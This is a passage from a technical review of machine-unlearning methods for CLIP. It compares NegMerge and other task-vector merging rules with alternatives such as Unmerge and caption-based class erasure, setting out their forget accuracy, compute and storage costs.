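The fine-tuning method affected forgetting far more than the merging rule did. On ViT-B/32, switching from ordinary to linearised fine-tuning lowered the single best vector's forget accuracy from 23.63% to 8.88%, a drop of almost 15 points. With ordinary fine-tuning, using NegMerge instead of the single best vector lowered it by 2.9 points. The first drop was five times as large as the second, and on ViT-B/16 it was almost ten times as large. Even MagMax, the weakest rule with linearised fine-tuning, had a forget accuracy at least 9 points lower than NegMerge with ordinary fine-tuning.

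Linearised models are slower to run, but changes to fine-tuning can also help a network that runs at normal speed. Liu and colleagues used attention-only training and a right-angle penalty. With a single vector per dataset, their forget accuracies were 2.6 to 5.1 points lower than NegMerge's, and their ImageNet accuracies were 2 to 4 points higher. Porrello and colleagues used penalised linearised fine-tuning and got forget accuracies about 14 to 17 points lower than NegMerge's.

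Comparisons between papers are only approximate, but small changes in the setup are unlikely to explain differences this large. Someone with a limited budget should probably improve the fine-tuning first and consider merging afterwards. The linearised results show that the two can be combined, though merging then helps less.

### Other model pools

Kim and colleagues also compared NegMerge with the single best vector on six other model pools, all using ViT-B/32. The table lists these pools after the main one, with forget accuracies averaged over the eight datasets.

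| What varied between runs | Models | Single best | NegMerge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortions (main pool) | 30 | 23.63% | 20.76% | 2.87 |
| Learning rate, weight decay, label smoothing | 16 | 22.80% | 21.69% | 1.11 |
| Learning rate, weight decay | 8 | 23.21% | 21.56% | 1.65 |
| Learning rate (three values), weight decay | 6 | 23.21% | 22.23% | 0.98 |
| Distortions, learning rate, weight decay, label smoothing | 64 | 24.05% | 22.65% | 1.40 |
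| Distortions, learning rate, weight decay | 32 | 21.31% | 19.37% | 1.94 |
| Distortions, learning rate (lower values), weight decay | 8 | 21.19% | 19.08% | 2.11 |

NegMerge beat a single vector in every pool, by about one to three points, with its largest lead in the main pool. These tests make it unlikely that the advantage depends on one lucky set of runs. They don't show whether the sign filter is responsible, because Kim and colleagues reported uniform merging only for the main pool, where averaging alone accounted for 1.1 points of the 2.9-point lead.

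The choice of pool mattered at least as much as the choice between NegMerge and a single vector. NegMerge's results ranged from 19.08% to 22.65% across pools, a wider spread than its lead over the single best vector in any pool. In the last two pools, the single best vector produced more forgetting than NegMerge did in four of the other pools.

In the last pool, which had only eight models, NegMerge forgot more than the single best vector on all eight datasets. Its average lead was 2.1 points, and more than half of that came from RESISC45, where its accuracy was 18.2% and the single best vector's was 27.2%. But NegMerge also kept about 0.4 points less ImageNet accuracy on average, which at the rates above would account for 1 to 2 points of forgetting. Most of its lead could therefore come from how closely each method approached the limit.

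The results for the pools of 32 and 64 models look inconsistent. The pools used the same settings, except that the larger one included each run both with and without label smoothing. If the smaller pool used no label smoothing, as seems likely, the larger one contained all of its settings and 32 more. The larger pool's single best vector should then have been at least as good, but it was 2.7 points worse. Perhaps the vector that looked best on held-out images did not forget most on the test images, or perhaps new training runs with the same settings gave different results. Either explanation would mean that the result of choosing the single best vector can vary by about as much as NegMerge's typical lead.

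### Random variation and replication

The main CLIP results have no error bars. Each number comes from one pool of copies per dataset, so the table alone doesn't show how much retraining the copies would change the ranking.

Kim and colleagues report three runs of NegMerge on ViT-B/32 at each of several smaller pool sizes. With five models in the pool, the standard deviation across runs was 1.2 points on RESISC45 and below 0.6 on each of the other datasets. If the datasets vary independently, the average over all eight would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 points.

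By that measure, the leads of 1.4 and 1.7 points on the smaller models are probably not due to chance, but the 0.4-point lead on ViT-L/14 could easily be due to chance. The three runs presumably used different selections from the same 30 fine-tuned copies. If so, they understate how much the results would vary with newly trained copies. They also don't measure how much the other rules' results vary.

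Another problem is that the researchers who designed NegMerge also ran all the competing rules. They chose the training recipe, the pool and the grid for λ, and these choices can change the results by as much as the gaps between the better methods. Nothing suggests that they treated the other rules unfairly, but an independent comparison on CLIP would be more useful than results from another pool by the same team, and nobody appears to have published one.

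The closest work on CLIP, *CATA* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026), does not fill this gap. It makes CLIP forget a series of ImageNet classes and merges the resulting task vectors with the same trimming and sign election as TIES-Merging. However, the vectors come from different forget requests, and the main baselines are other kinds of unlearning method, such as gradient ascent, rather than other merging rules.

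*Unmerge* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) independently tested NegMerge on ordinary image classifiers, comparing it with a single negated vector. The comparison used a score that equals 1 when the model's accuracies match those of the retrained reference. When a pre-trained network was made to forget groups of five CIFAR-100 classes, NegMerge averaged 0.860 and the single vector 0.858. When the network was made to forget cats and dogs from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the scores were 0.816 and 0.789.

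## Why does agreement in sign help and choosing the largest changes hurt?

NegMerge is based on the guess that weight changes with the same sign in every fine-tuning run come from the forget set, while changes whose sign varies come from the training settings. Tests by Kim and colleagues supported the first part of this guess more than the second. Changes with a consistent sign make CLIP forget more for the same loss of accuracy on ImageNet, but changes with varying signs also make it forget a lot.

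Requiring agreement in sign has a precedent in ordinary training. The AND-mask in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) compares gradients from d environments, which are groups of training data that differ in some way. It sets a gradient entry to zero unless the entry has the same sign in at least t of them, so that the model learns what the environments have in common. NegMerge applies the strictest version (t = d) to finished task vectors, which all come from training on the same images rather than on different groups of data.

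The runs agree on the sign of a weight's change far more often than they would by chance. If signs were coin flips, five runs would all agree on one weight in 16, and thirty runs on about one in 537 million. With thirty runs on Cars, they agreed on 9.7% of the weights, or about 18% of those that fine-tuning changed. The runs clearly have something in common, which could include effects of the shared training procedure as well as the car photographs.

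### Disagreeing weights also make CLIP forget

Kim and colleagues split the uniform average of 30 ViT-B/32 task vectors into the weights that agree in sign (NegMerge) and those that disagree. They negated each part separately, choosing λ by the 95% rule. ImageNet accuracy averaged between 60.4% and 60.7% for all three versions. The table gives forget accuracy, with the original values from Ilharco and colleagues.

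| Forget set | Original | Disagreeing weights only | All weights | Agreeing weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 59.6% | 40.2% | 31.7% | 27.4% |
| DTD | 44.1% | 31.9% | 29.6% | 27.2% |
| EuroSAT | 45.9% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 7.9% |
| GTSRB | 32.5% | 9.1% | 7.0% | 6.2% |
| MNIST | 48.7% | 24.0% | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| RESISC45 | 60.7% | 32.3% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| SUN397 | 63.2% | 58.3% | 51.4% | 47.2% |
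| SVHN | 31.5% | 8.8% | 7.3% | 7.2% |
| Average | 48.3% | 27.0% | 22.5% | 20.8% |

The agreeing weights did best on seven datasets and tied with the full average on MNIST. But the disagreeing weights alone lowered average accuracy by 21 points, more than three quarters of the drop the agreeing weights caused. In experiments by Ilharco and colleagues, a random vector lowered it by less than 3 points, so the disagreeing weights can't be just by-products of the settings. The original guess fits SUN397 best, where the disagreeing weights lowered accuracy by 5 points and the agreeing ones by 16.

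Kim and colleagues also show heat maps of the image regions that most influence the model's answer, for one cloud and one airplane from RESISC45. The model still relied on the cloud, much as the original did, after they subtracted the disagreeing weights, but not after they subtracted the agreeing ones. This matches the accuracies in the table, though two images provide little additional evidence.

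### How noise affects each rule

A simple model can explain both the forgetting that comes from disagreeing weights and the poor results of MagMax. Suppose every run changes a weight by a shared amount plus random noise. The noise is independent between runs and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With 30 runs, the rules would typically give these values:

| Shared change | Uniform | TIES-Merging without trimming | MagMax | Chance that NegMerge keeps the weight |
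|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.2 | ±0.8 | ±2.3 | almost 0% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 50% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 96% |

The first row shows a weight that the forget set doesn't affect. Uniform merging almost cancels the noise, while MagMax picks the most extreme of 30 random values. Choosing λ separately doesn't fix this, because λ scales all the changes equally. Under MagMax, the pure-noise weight moves nearly half as far as a weight with a shared change of 3, compared with about 6% under uniform merging. Random changes lower ImageNet accuracy without causing much selective forgetting, so they use up the accuracy loss that the 95% rule allows.

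As the last column shows, a weight with a shared change of 1 has a 99.4% chance that at least one of the 30 runs moves it the other way, in which case NegMerge discards it. The discarded weights would therefore include many real but modest effects of the forget set, as the ablation suggests. Requiring less than unanimous agreement would keep more of these effects, but also more noise.

Real training noise is neither independent nor the same size for every weight, and the model doesn't predict every result. For example, it predicts that TIES-Merging will forget more than MagMax, but TIES-Merging forgot slightly less on two of the three CLIP models. Trimming may partly explain this.

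Kim and colleagues' variants of NegMerge make it possible to separate the sign filter from the choice of the largest change. These are the average forget accuracies on ViT-B/32:

| How the rule combines the runs | All weights | Agreeing weights only |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 22.5% (uniform) | 20.8% (NegMerge) |
| Largest change | 25.2% (MagMax) | 23.0% |

Choosing the largest change instead of the average raised forget accuracy by 2.7 points without the filter and by 2.2 with it. The filter lowered forget accuracy by 1.7 points with averaging and by 2.2 with the largest change. The two effects are therefore largely separate, and changing weights on which the runs disagree is only part of MagMax's problem.

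Choosing the largest change forgets less partly because it gives up less ImageNet accuracy. MagMax kept 0.4 points more ImageNet accuracy than uniform merging, and the filtered version kept 0.2 points more than NegMerge. After adjusting for these differences using the trade-off between forgetting and ImageNet accuracy in Park and Cho's experiments, a penalty of one to two points remains in each case.

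### Does NegMerge work because it changes fewer weights?

Kim and colleagues also suggest that NegMerge forgets better because it changes fewer weights. It changes 5% to 10% of the weights in ViT-B/32, while TIES-Merging and MagMax change about half.

This contrast partly reflects how Kim and colleagues counted. Even a single task vector is 47.55% zeros on every dataset, mainly because they froze some of the layers. The difference is still very large among the weights that fine-tuning changed. NegMerge alters between 10% and 18% of them, TIES-Merging more than 90%, and MagMax all of them.

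Among the other methods, however, the share of zeros doesn't predict forgetting. The single best vector and MagMax have the same share, but their average forget accuracies are 23.6% and 25.2%. TIES-Merging has slightly more zeros than either and the highest forget accuracy, 26.2%. In the sign ablation for Cars, the part where signs disagree changes about 43% of the model's weights and the full average changes about 52%, yet the full average causes more forgetting.

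Varying the number of merged vectors is another test, because NegMerge produces more zeros when it merges more vectors. The figures below are averages over the eight forget sets.

| Vectors merged | Zeros in the merged vector | Forget accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.3% | 22.6% | 60.7% |
| 10 | 87.4% | 21.2% | 60.5% |
| 20 | 91.5% | 20.7% | 60.4% |
| 25 | 92.3% | 20.9% | 60.4% |
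| 30 | 93.0% | 20.8% | 60.4% |

Most of the improvement comes between five and ten vectors, and there is none beyond 20. The increase in zeros also slows down, but the extra zeros don't seem to help. Merging more vectors also averages out more noise, so even the early improvement may not come from the zeros.

On Cars, forget accuracy was lowest with 15 vectors, at 26.0%, and rose to 27.4% with 30. But 15 may not be better, because ImageNet accuracy was also 0.4 points lower with 15. At the rates above, that difference would account for 1.0 to 1.7 points of forget accuracy, about the size of the 1.4-point gap.

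A test that separates agreement from sparsity would have to negate a vector with as many zeros as NegMerge's, but choose the zeros without looking at signs. For instance, it could take the uniform average and keep as many weights in each layer as NegMerge does, chosen at random or by size. Kim and colleagues report no such test. Their sign ablation doesn't replace it, since on Cars the disagreeing part changes more than four times as many weights as the agreeing part.

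Work on language models suggests that it matters which weight changes a rule keeps. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025), fine-tuned models still lost much of their earlier knowledge when they kept only the largest 15% of their weight changes. They lost much less when the 15% were selected by a rule designed to protect that knowledge. The experiment kept the new ability instead of subtracting it, but it shows that sparsity alone doesn't protect what a model already knows.

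### Adding the merged vector instead of subtracting it

If NegMerge isolates the changes that belong to the forget set, adding its vector should improve CLIP's accuracy on that dataset with little loss of accuracy on ImageNet. Kim and colleagues tested this on three datasets with ViT-B/32. Each cell gives accuracy on the dataset, then on ImageNet.

| Vector added | Cars | DTD | SUN397 |
|---|---|---|---|
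| None | 59.6% / 66.7% | 43.9% / 66.7% | 63.3% / 66.7% |
| Single best | 86.6% / 52.7% | 76.9% / 48.4% | 76.5% / 55.7% |
| Uniform | 87.2% / 55.3% | 79.0% / 52.8% | 76.0% / 57.1% |
| Greedy | 87.5% / 55.2% | 79.3% / 52.8% | 76.2% / 57.1% |
| NegMerge | 87.1% / 61.7% | 76.3% / 63.0% | 76.3% / 63.4% |

On Cars, the NegMerge vector raised accuracy as much as the uniform one did, but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 5.0 points instead of 11.4. The result on SUN397 was similar. This is good evidence that most of the discarded changes are unnecessary for recognising cars when the agreeing ones are kept. The disagreeing weights may have made CLIP forget in the ablation because their effect partly duplicates that of the agreeing ones.

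The test would be more convincing if the vectors had the same effective length. NegMerge's vector is shorter than the uniform one, since it is the same average with many entries set to zero. Scaling down the uniform vector might also have preserved some ImageNet accuracy without losing much accuracy on Cars. There is some sign of this on DTD, where the NegMerge vector kept 10 points more on ImageNet but gained 2.7 points less on DTD. With negation, where λ brings every merging rule to about the same ImageNet accuracy, NegMerge leads uniform merging by 4.3 points on Cars, 2.4 on DTD and 4.2 on SUN397.

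### The runs agree more in deeper layers

The runs disagree most in the layers closest to the input image. Kim and colleagues measured the share of zeros in the merged Cars vector at different depths:

| Part of the image encoder | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch embedding (first step) | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| First third of the layers | 73.4% | 83.5% |
| Middle third | 68.4% | 76.4% |
| Last third | 62.9% | 73.3% |

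The layer figures for ViT-B/32 are all well below the 90.3% for the whole Cars vector, so they must have been counted differently, and only the trend across layers is reliable. Kim and colleagues suggest that early layers hold general knowledge, which fine-tuning distorts more easily, while later layers hold task-specific knowledge. Their choice of pool could also contribute to the trend. The 30 runs differed in how they distorted the training images, and the patch embedding may be especially sensitive to this because it works directly on the pixels. A pool that varied only the learning rate might show a different pattern.

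Tang and colleagues found independent evidence that early layers are a bad place to edit. Their unlearning method, Unmerge, estimates which directions in each layer's inputs matter for the forget set and which matter for the retain set. In ResNet-50, the overlap between the two sets of directions, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.8–1.0 in the early blocks to 0.4–0.6 in the last. When they left the first 35 or 40 convolutional layers unchanged (nearly all of the network's layers are convolutional), the network still forgot as much, and its accuracy on other images was 2 to 5 points higher.

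NegMerge may therefore owe some of its advantage to changing the early layers less. But NegMerge doesn't check whether ImageNet needs the weights it changes, and thirty runs can all change a weight that matters for both cars and dogs. Tang and colleagues attribute the lower scores of NegMerge and a single negated vector in their tests to this kind of overlap, which Unmerge explicitly penalises.

### Theory, and an explanation based on variance

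Kim and colleagues acknowledge that NegMerge "currently lacks theoretical justification". Their appendix argues informally that setting more weights to zero keeps the edited model closer to the original, in a region where the loss is low and the model is stable. For ordinary negation, *Task Vector Bases* (2025) proves that subtracting one task vector raises the loss on another task only slightly if the two tasks' vectors are nearly at right angles and fine-tuning made small changes.

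Both arguments concern what the model keeps. Forgetting is supposed to raise the loss on the forget set, and the original model has forgotten nothing, so staying close to it can't explain stronger forgetting. Closeness may be a weakness if traces of the dataset remain. Kim and colleagues also argue that results should keep improving as the pool of vectors grows, but accuracy on the forget set levels off at about 20 vectors.

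Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Task Simplex Arithmetic*, explain the differences between runs without dividing the weights into relevant and irrelevant ones. They observe that unlearning works less well when the models' predictions vary more between fine-tuning settings. Averaging the predictions of many edited models reduces this variance and improves unlearning, but training and running that many models takes a lot of compute.

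Their solution is to treat the Q available task vectors as the corners of a simplex, which is a line segment for two vectors, a triangle for three, and so on. Every point in it is a weighted average of the task vectors, with weights w_q that are at least zero and add up to one. They average the outputs of the models at all these points:

f̄(x) = E_w[ f(x; θ_pre − λ Σ_q w_q τ_q) ],

where w is uniformly random over the simplex. Dong and colleagues derive a closed form for this average over infinitely many models, so nobody has to sample and run them one by one.

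This differs from uniform merging, which uses only the model at the centre of the simplex. If the outputs changed in a straight line with the weights, as they do after linearised fine-tuning, the two would be identical. Otherwise, a standard second-order expansion gives

f̄(x) ≈ f(x; θ_pre − λτ_uniform) + λ² · tr(HS) / (2(Q + 1)),

where H contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights and S is the covariance of the Q task vectors. The correction grows with the differences between the runs and with the curvature of the model. For a given S it shrinks as the pool grows, with a factor of 1/4 for three vectors and 1/31 for thirty. In a large pool the method should therefore behave much like uniform merging, unless λτ is too large for the expansion to hold.

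The variance explanation fits the sign ablation better than the original guess behind NegMerge, because it allows every weight to carry some information about the forget set. It also fits MagMax's poor results, since picking extreme values preserves the differences between runs. It doesn't explain why NegMerge beats uniform merging, which already averages all the runs. Perhaps the sign filter reduces the variance further, but it does so by leaving the simplex of weighted averages, because no weighted average of 30 task vectors could set millions of chosen weights to exactly zero.

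## How much training and data does the method still need?

"Without retraining" means without repeating CLIP's original training. The method still requires fine-tuning, labelled images from the dataset to be forgotten, and other images to check what the model has kept. This is little work for one task vector, but merging multiplies the fine-tuning by the number of copies in the model pool, which was 30 in Kim and colleagues' main experiments.

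### Counting the work

Kim and colleagues also trained each copy for longer than Ilharco and colleagues did, because they distorted the training images. They made 100 passes over DTD, 70 over Cars, 30 over MNIST and SVHN, and 40 over each of the other four datasets. Cars has about 8,100 training photographs, so one run processes about 570,000 images, counting repeats, and thirty runs process about 17 million. That is 67 times as many as Ilharco and colleagues needed for their single Cars vector, but only about 1/750 of the 12.8 billion images processed in CLIP's original training. Training even a large pool therefore takes much less computation than retraining CLIP from scratch.

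The search for λ adds further work. The usual grid has 20 values besides zero, so finding the best of 30 single vectors takes 600 tests, while one merged vector takes 20. The table gives a rough estimate of the total work for Cars, assuming that training on an image takes three times the work of classifying one and that each test of λ uses 50,000 ImageNet images.

| Approach | Fine-tuning runs | Tests of λ | Total work, in millions of images classified |
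|---|---|---|---|
| One vector, settings fixed in advance | 1 | 20 | 2.7 |
| NegMerge, 10 vectors | 10 | 20 | 18 |
| NegMerge, 30 vectors | 30 | 20 | 52 |
| Best single vector of 30 | 30 | 600 | 81 |

On these assumptions, merging 30 vectors takes about a third less work than picking the best of them, but 19 times as much as training one vector and using it. If ImageNet accuracy falls steadily as λ grows, repeatedly halving the range finds the highest acceptable value in about five tests instead of 20, and merging then takes only about an eighth less work than picking the best vector.

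The easiest way to reduce the computation that merging requires is to use fewer fine-tuned copies of the model. With NegMerge, the model forgot nearly as much using ten task vectors as it did using thirty.

### When the pool is free

Kim and colleagues argue that the pool requires no extra training, because people who tune their training settings typically fine-tune 10 to 30 copies anyway. The argument is fair when the comparison is with someone who would have trained 30 copies and picked the best.

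The single recipe of Ilharco and colleagues produced about as much forgetting as the best of 30 vectors. For a user who already has settings that good, 29 of the 30 training runs are extra work.

The argument also weakens with each new request. Good training settings for Cars may well work for traffic signs, but the Cars task vectors are useless there, so NegMerge needs a new pool for each request. Tang and colleagues trained new vectors for every request in their tests on ordinary image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, unlearning with a single negated vector took 4 seconds, and NegMerge with three vectors took 11. On Tiny ImageNet, the times were 18 and 54 seconds.

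A real search for settings would also include some bad runs, such as ones with too high a learning rate. The user would have to remove these before using NegMerge, because one bad run can erase changes that all the other runs share.

### Merging time and storage

Merging itself is quick. Kim and colleagues timed it for 30 ViT-B/32 models fine-tuned on Cars, with both ordinary and linearised fine-tuning:

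| Merging rule | Ordinary | Linearised |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 12 s | 19 s |
| MagMax | 24 s | 164 s |
| NegMerge | 37 s | 194 s |
| TIES-Merging | 128 s | 378 s |
| Greedy | 607 s | 1,696 s |

TIES-Merging must find the largest entries of every vector before trimming the rest. Greedy merging is the slowest because it repeatedly tests models on retain images. The differences in time between the other rules are small compared with the time for 30 fine-tuning runs.

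The rules also differ in whether they require storing all the models. Uniform merging needs only a running sum, so each model copy can be deleted once its task vector has been added. MagMax needs only the largest change so far for each weight.

NegMerge can work in the same way. Kim and colleagues keep a mask that marks the weights on which all runs have agreed so far, and update it after each run. In the four-weight example used earlier, the first two task vectors were (5, −1, 3, 2) and (4, 3, −2, 1). They agree on the first and last weights, so the running sum is (9, 0, 0, 3), and the two zeros are now permanent. Adding the third vector, (6, 1, −4, 3), gives (15, 0, 0, 6), and dividing by three gives the merged vector (5, 0, 0, 2). But nobody can undo a bad run later without the earlier models, because the sum no longer contains the changes that run erased.

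Kim and colleagues say that TIES-Merging cannot use such a mechanism. A simple mask would not work, since the winning sign for a weight may change as more vectors are added, but the method still doesn't need to store every model. For each weight, it is enough to keep a running sum and count of the positive changes, and the same for the negative ones. After the last run, the sum with the larger magnitude determines the sign, and dividing that sum by its count gives the merged value. This takes between two and three times the space of one model, regardless of the number of runs.

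Only greedy merging has to keep the whole pool of models, because it ranks them all before it starts. Thirty copies of ViT-L/14's image encoder, with about 300 million weights each, take up roughly 36 gigabytes, which is inconvenient but not expensive to store.

Kim and colleagues also expect NegMerge to reduce memory use when the model runs, since its merged vector is mostly zeros. But the zeros only reduce the memory needed to store the vector, not the memory needed to run the edited CLIP.

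### Who needs which data

Every rule needs labelled images of the forget set. If the aim is to remove an ability, such as recognising cars, anyone can collect suitable photographs. But the requirement is a problem if a company has already deleted the images it wants the model to forget.

Only greedy merging uses retain images during the merge itself, but in the CLIP experiments every merging rule needs labelled retain images for the λ search. The sample must be fairly large because the 95% rule allows ViT-B/32 a loss of only about 3.2 points. An accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points when measured on 1,000 images and 0.5 points on 10,000. Testing the original and edited models on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

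Tang and colleagues tried choosing the scaling coefficient for their method, Unmerge, without retain images. They took the smallest value that brought forget accuracy down to 1%. For one group of CIFAR-100 classes, this rule picked the best value on the grid in five of six cases and came very close in the sixth. It failed on some harder requests, where no value on the grid reached 1% or the chosen value damaged the model far too much. The rule would be risky for CLIP, since ordinary negation of SUN397 reaches the ImageNet limit while forget accuracy is still about 50%.

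### Finding the forget component inside an existing update

Unmerge needs no fine-tuning on the forget set. It starts from a model already trained on forget and retain images together, and looks for the part of that training update that comes from the forget images.

Tang and colleagues pass both kinds of image through the network and record the inputs to each layer. They then find the main directions in which those inputs vary. Let τ be the layer's whole update, τ_F the part to be subtracted, and P_F and P_R the projections onto the main directions of the forget and retain inputs. For each layer, Unmerge minimises

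‖(τ − τ_F)P_F‖² + μ‖τ_F P_R‖² + γ‖τ_F‖²,

and the new weights are W_ft − λτ_F. The first term makes the remaining update have little effect on forget images. The second makes the subtracted part have little effect on retain images, and the third keeps it small. The numbers μ and γ set how much the last two terms count.

The problem is convex and has a single best solution, given by a small matrix equation. For a forget direction that has cosine σ with the retain directions, the solution subtracts a fraction 1/(1 + γ + μσ²) of the update along that direction. With μ = 5 and γ = 0.5, which Tang and colleagues used for a pre-trained network, the fraction is 67% for a direction that only the forget images use and 15% for one that both sets share completely. Instead of solving the equation exactly, they run 100 short optimisation steps, which together take less than a second. More than 95% of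 the running time is spent passing the images through the network and finding the directions.

The table compares Unmerge with the task-vector methods on a pre-trained ResNet-50. The score is 1 when all three accuracies match those of the retrained reference. For Unmerge, the table shows the best-scoring version on each dataset.

| Dataset and method | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Score | Time |
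|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, retrained | 0.0% | 100.0% | 80.5% | 1 | – |
| CIFAR-100, one negated vector | 2.3% | 95.1% | 72.8% | 0.858 | 4 s |
| CIFAR-100, NegMerge | 3.4% | 95.8% | 73.5% | 0.860 | 11 s |
| CIFAR-100, Unmerge | 0.1% | 99.8% | 79.3% | 0.985 | 8 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, retrained | 0.0% | 100.0% | 74.5% | 1 | – |
| Tiny ImageNet, one negated vector | 0.3% | 89.7% | 62.6% | 0.789 | 18 s |
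| Tiny ImageNet, NegMerge | 0.9% | 91.6% | 64.3% | 0.816 | 54 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, Unmerge | 0.0% | 99.9% | 73.6% | 0.990 | 99 s |

Unmerge does much less damage to the other classes, but it isn't consistently faster. It also uses retain images to construct the edit, which the other two methods don't. When Tang and colleagues removed the retain term for one group of CIFAR-100 classes, the score fell from 0.987 to 0.817, which is no better than the task-vector methods usually achieve. Much of Unmerge's advantage therefore seems to come from those images. NegMerge also had only three vectors to merge, far fewer than the 10 to 30 that Kim and colleagues recommend.

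Tang and colleagues tested Unmerge on ResNet-50 and a small Vision Transformer, ViT-S/16, and did a preliminary test on a language model, but they did not test it on CLIP. Unmerge is suited to removing classes and concepts, not random individual examples. One difficulty is that OpenAI's CLIP has no earlier pre-trained version to subtract. A possible solution is to treat all its weights as the update, as Tang and colleagues did for networks trained from scratch. When they tried this on a pre-trained network, two versions of Unmerge did about as well as before or better, and the third's score fell from 0.987 to 0.942.

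### Removing classes by name

For CLIP itself, there is a method that needs neither training nor images. Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing CLIP Memories*, use only the names of the classes to forget and to retain. Let the columns of T_f and T_r be the caption embeddings of these two groups. They look for a matrix W that minimises

‖W − I‖² + a‖W T_f‖² + b‖W T_r − T_r‖²,

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The three terms keep W close to that, shrink the forget captions and leave the retain captions alone. The solution is

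W = (I + b T_r T_rᵀ)(I + a T_f T_fᵀ + b T_r T_rᵀ)⁻¹.

CLIP then multiplies every image embedding by W before comparing it with the captions. If there is one class to forget, with a = 100 and b = 0, this reduces the part of an image's embedding that points towards the class's caption to 1/101 of its size. The image encoder below the final projection stays the same.

Mishra and colleagues removed 40% of the classes in each of four datasets. On ViT-B/32, accuracy changed as follows:

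| Dataset | Forgotten classes | Retained classes |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (varied objects) | 83.8% → 0.0% | 95.1% → 94.4% |
| Oxford Flowers | 71.8% → 0.0% | 70.5% → 69.1% |
| Stanford Cars | 82.2% → 0.4% | 81.5% → 75.4% |
| Stanford Dogs | 80.4% → 0.0% | 60.2% → 50.3% |

The method removes the forgotten classes almost completely, but it also lowers accuracy on the remaining classes. The drop is smallest for the varied objects of Caltech101 and largest for dog breeds, whose captions presumably have similar embeddings. On CUB, a set of 200 bird species, removing 50 species lowered accuracy on the other 150 from 38.5% to 25.6%.

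These figures aren't comparable with those for negation. CLIP starts at 82% on Cars here, compared with 59.6% in the eight-dataset test, probably because it had fewer captions to choose from. The results also need some caution because forget accuracy on Cars is 7.5% in one test and 5.3% in another, although both appear to use a = 100 and b = 1. The edit itself needs no images, but Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP before unlearning in two further experiments, on Tiny ImageNet and Mini-ImageNet.

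The method looks best suited to removing a few classes. When Mishra and colleagues removed only three, accuracy on other datasets fell by at most 2.3 points. Embeddings in the smaller CLIP models have 512 dimensions, so the 397 captions of SUN397 could take up most of the directions, and removing them all would leave few for representing anything else.

*Selective, Controlled and Domain-Agnostic Unlearning in Pretrained CLIP* (Mishra, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that adds an artificial image for each class to its caption. Afterwards, accuracy on the forgotten classes was 18% to 23% in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and accuracy on the retained classes fell by less than one point. If images of the unwanted class are available, a single gradient may be enough. *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* (2024) describes edits to one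 layer of ViT-B/32 that lowered accuracy on each of seven ImageNet classes to zero, while average accuracy on the rest fell by 0.03 to 2.03 points.

### Moving a negation to another model

Ordinary task vectors work only on the model they came from, so someone with six CLIP-type models has to fine-tune all six. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park and Cho fine-tune one and transfer the edit to the others.

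They record how fine-tuning changed the model's outputs rather than its weights. They measure how much it raised or lowered the cosine similarity between each test image and each class caption. The resulting table has one row per image and one column per caption, so its shape doesn't depend on the model. To negate the task in another model, they reverse the signs in the table and multiply by λ. They then use least squares to find a change to that model's last layer that shifts its similarities by these amounts.

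The receiving model needs only the class names and 30 unlabelled images per class, which is 300 images for a ten-class dataset and 11,910 for SUN397. The fit uses no retain images. Fine-tuning the source model still requires labels, but a single run can be reused for every receiving model. Changing λ requires no further fitting.

Park and Cho also tried a more flexible edit, in which they trained a small add-on throughout the image encoder to produce the same shifts. Training takes about ten minutes on one graphics processor for an edit that combines two tasks. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

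| Edit | Forget set | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, ordinary negation, λ = 1 | −30.1 | −13.4 | −1.6 |
| Same model, last layer, λ = 1 | −36.3 | −2.7 | −4.2 |
| Same model, add-on, λ = 1 | −31.9 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Different model, last layer, λ = 0.5 | −23.0 | −1.0 | −1.7 |
| Different model, last layer, λ = 1 | −35.2 | −4.5 | −6.7 |
| Different model, add-on, λ = 1 | −26.0 | −1.8 | −0.7 |

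Within one model, the add-on forgot slightly more than ordinary negation and did far less damage to CIFAR-100. This suggests that much of the damage from ordinary negation can be avoided even without retain images. The results across different models cover 240 combinations of source, target and dataset for the last-layer edit at λ = 1, but only 48 for the add-on.

A last-layer edit taken from another model would fail the 95% rule at λ = 1, where it leaves only 91% of the original ImageNet accuracy, but it passes comfortably at λ = 0.5. Park and Cho also tested stronger edits on the four models whose last layer can absorb the change directly. Beyond λ = 1, accuracy on the forget set and on both control sets fell at about the same rate, so the edit was no longer selective. As forgetting neared completion, removing the last eight points of forget-set accuracy lowered accuracy on the control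 data by 25 points.

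## What happens when several datasets must be forgotten?

The experiments so far start from the original CLIP for each forget set, so no model has to forget two datasets. In practice, requests may arrive one after another, and each new edit must preserve the earlier ones. The simplest approach is to compute a task vector for every forget set and subtract them all. This can fail because subtracting one vector can partly restore what subtracting another removed.

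### How one request undoes another

Suppose the vector for cars changes three weights by (5, 0, 3) and the vector for traffic signs changes them by (0, 4, −3). Subtracting only the cars vector moves the weights by (−5, 0, −3). Subtracting both moves them by (−5, −4, 0), which leaves the third weight at its original value and undoes any forgetting of cars that depended on changing it.

If L_1 is the loss on the first forget set, subtracting λτ_2 changes it by about −λτ_2·∇L_1. Subtracting τ_2 therefore improves the model's performance on the first dataset if fine-tuning on the second would hurt it. When the datasets share useful features, subtracting τ_2 also makes the model forget more of the first.

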